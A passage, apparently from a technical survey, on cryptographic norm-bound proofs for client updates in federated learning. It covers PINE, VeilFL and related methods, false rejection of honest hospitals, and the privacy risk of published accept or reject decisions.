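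Communication overhead is becoming less of an obstacle. *PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2023) checks the exact Euclidean norm of an update that a client has split between two servers. For updates with many coordinates, the check adds a few percent to communication, whereas earlier methods multiplied it by 16 to 32.

Like CustodianFL's proof, these proofs show that the arithmetic is correct, but not that the threshold is well chosen. An honest hospital can't produce a valid proof if its update is longer than the limit. Aljumaily and colleagues prove that, apart from rounding, their test gives the same answer whether or not the update is hidden, so encryption does not change the false rejection rates reported earlier for PVBRF-ID. A public audit confirms that every accepted update entered the sum, but not that the decisions to accept or reject updates were correct.

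The cryptography can add a small error. According to *VeilFL* (2026), which uses PINE, an honest client within the limit fails to generate a proof with probability at most $\varepsilon_c$. Over $T$ rounds, the chance of any such failure is at most $T\varepsilon_c$. If $\varepsilon_c$ were one in a million, this would be 0.05% over 500 rounds, far less than the error from a badly chosen threshold. If the length limit is public, an honest client can shorten its update to avoid rejection, though this reduces the update's influence.

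None of these methods limits the lifetime false rejection rate. Such a limit could still be set when updates are hidden, because an e-process needs only the accept-or-reject decisions, which the servers in Aljumaily and colleagues' method see for every site in every round. The servers would also need to know how often honest sites can fail the test. Because the servers publish each decision, a long record could reveal which honest sites have unusual data.
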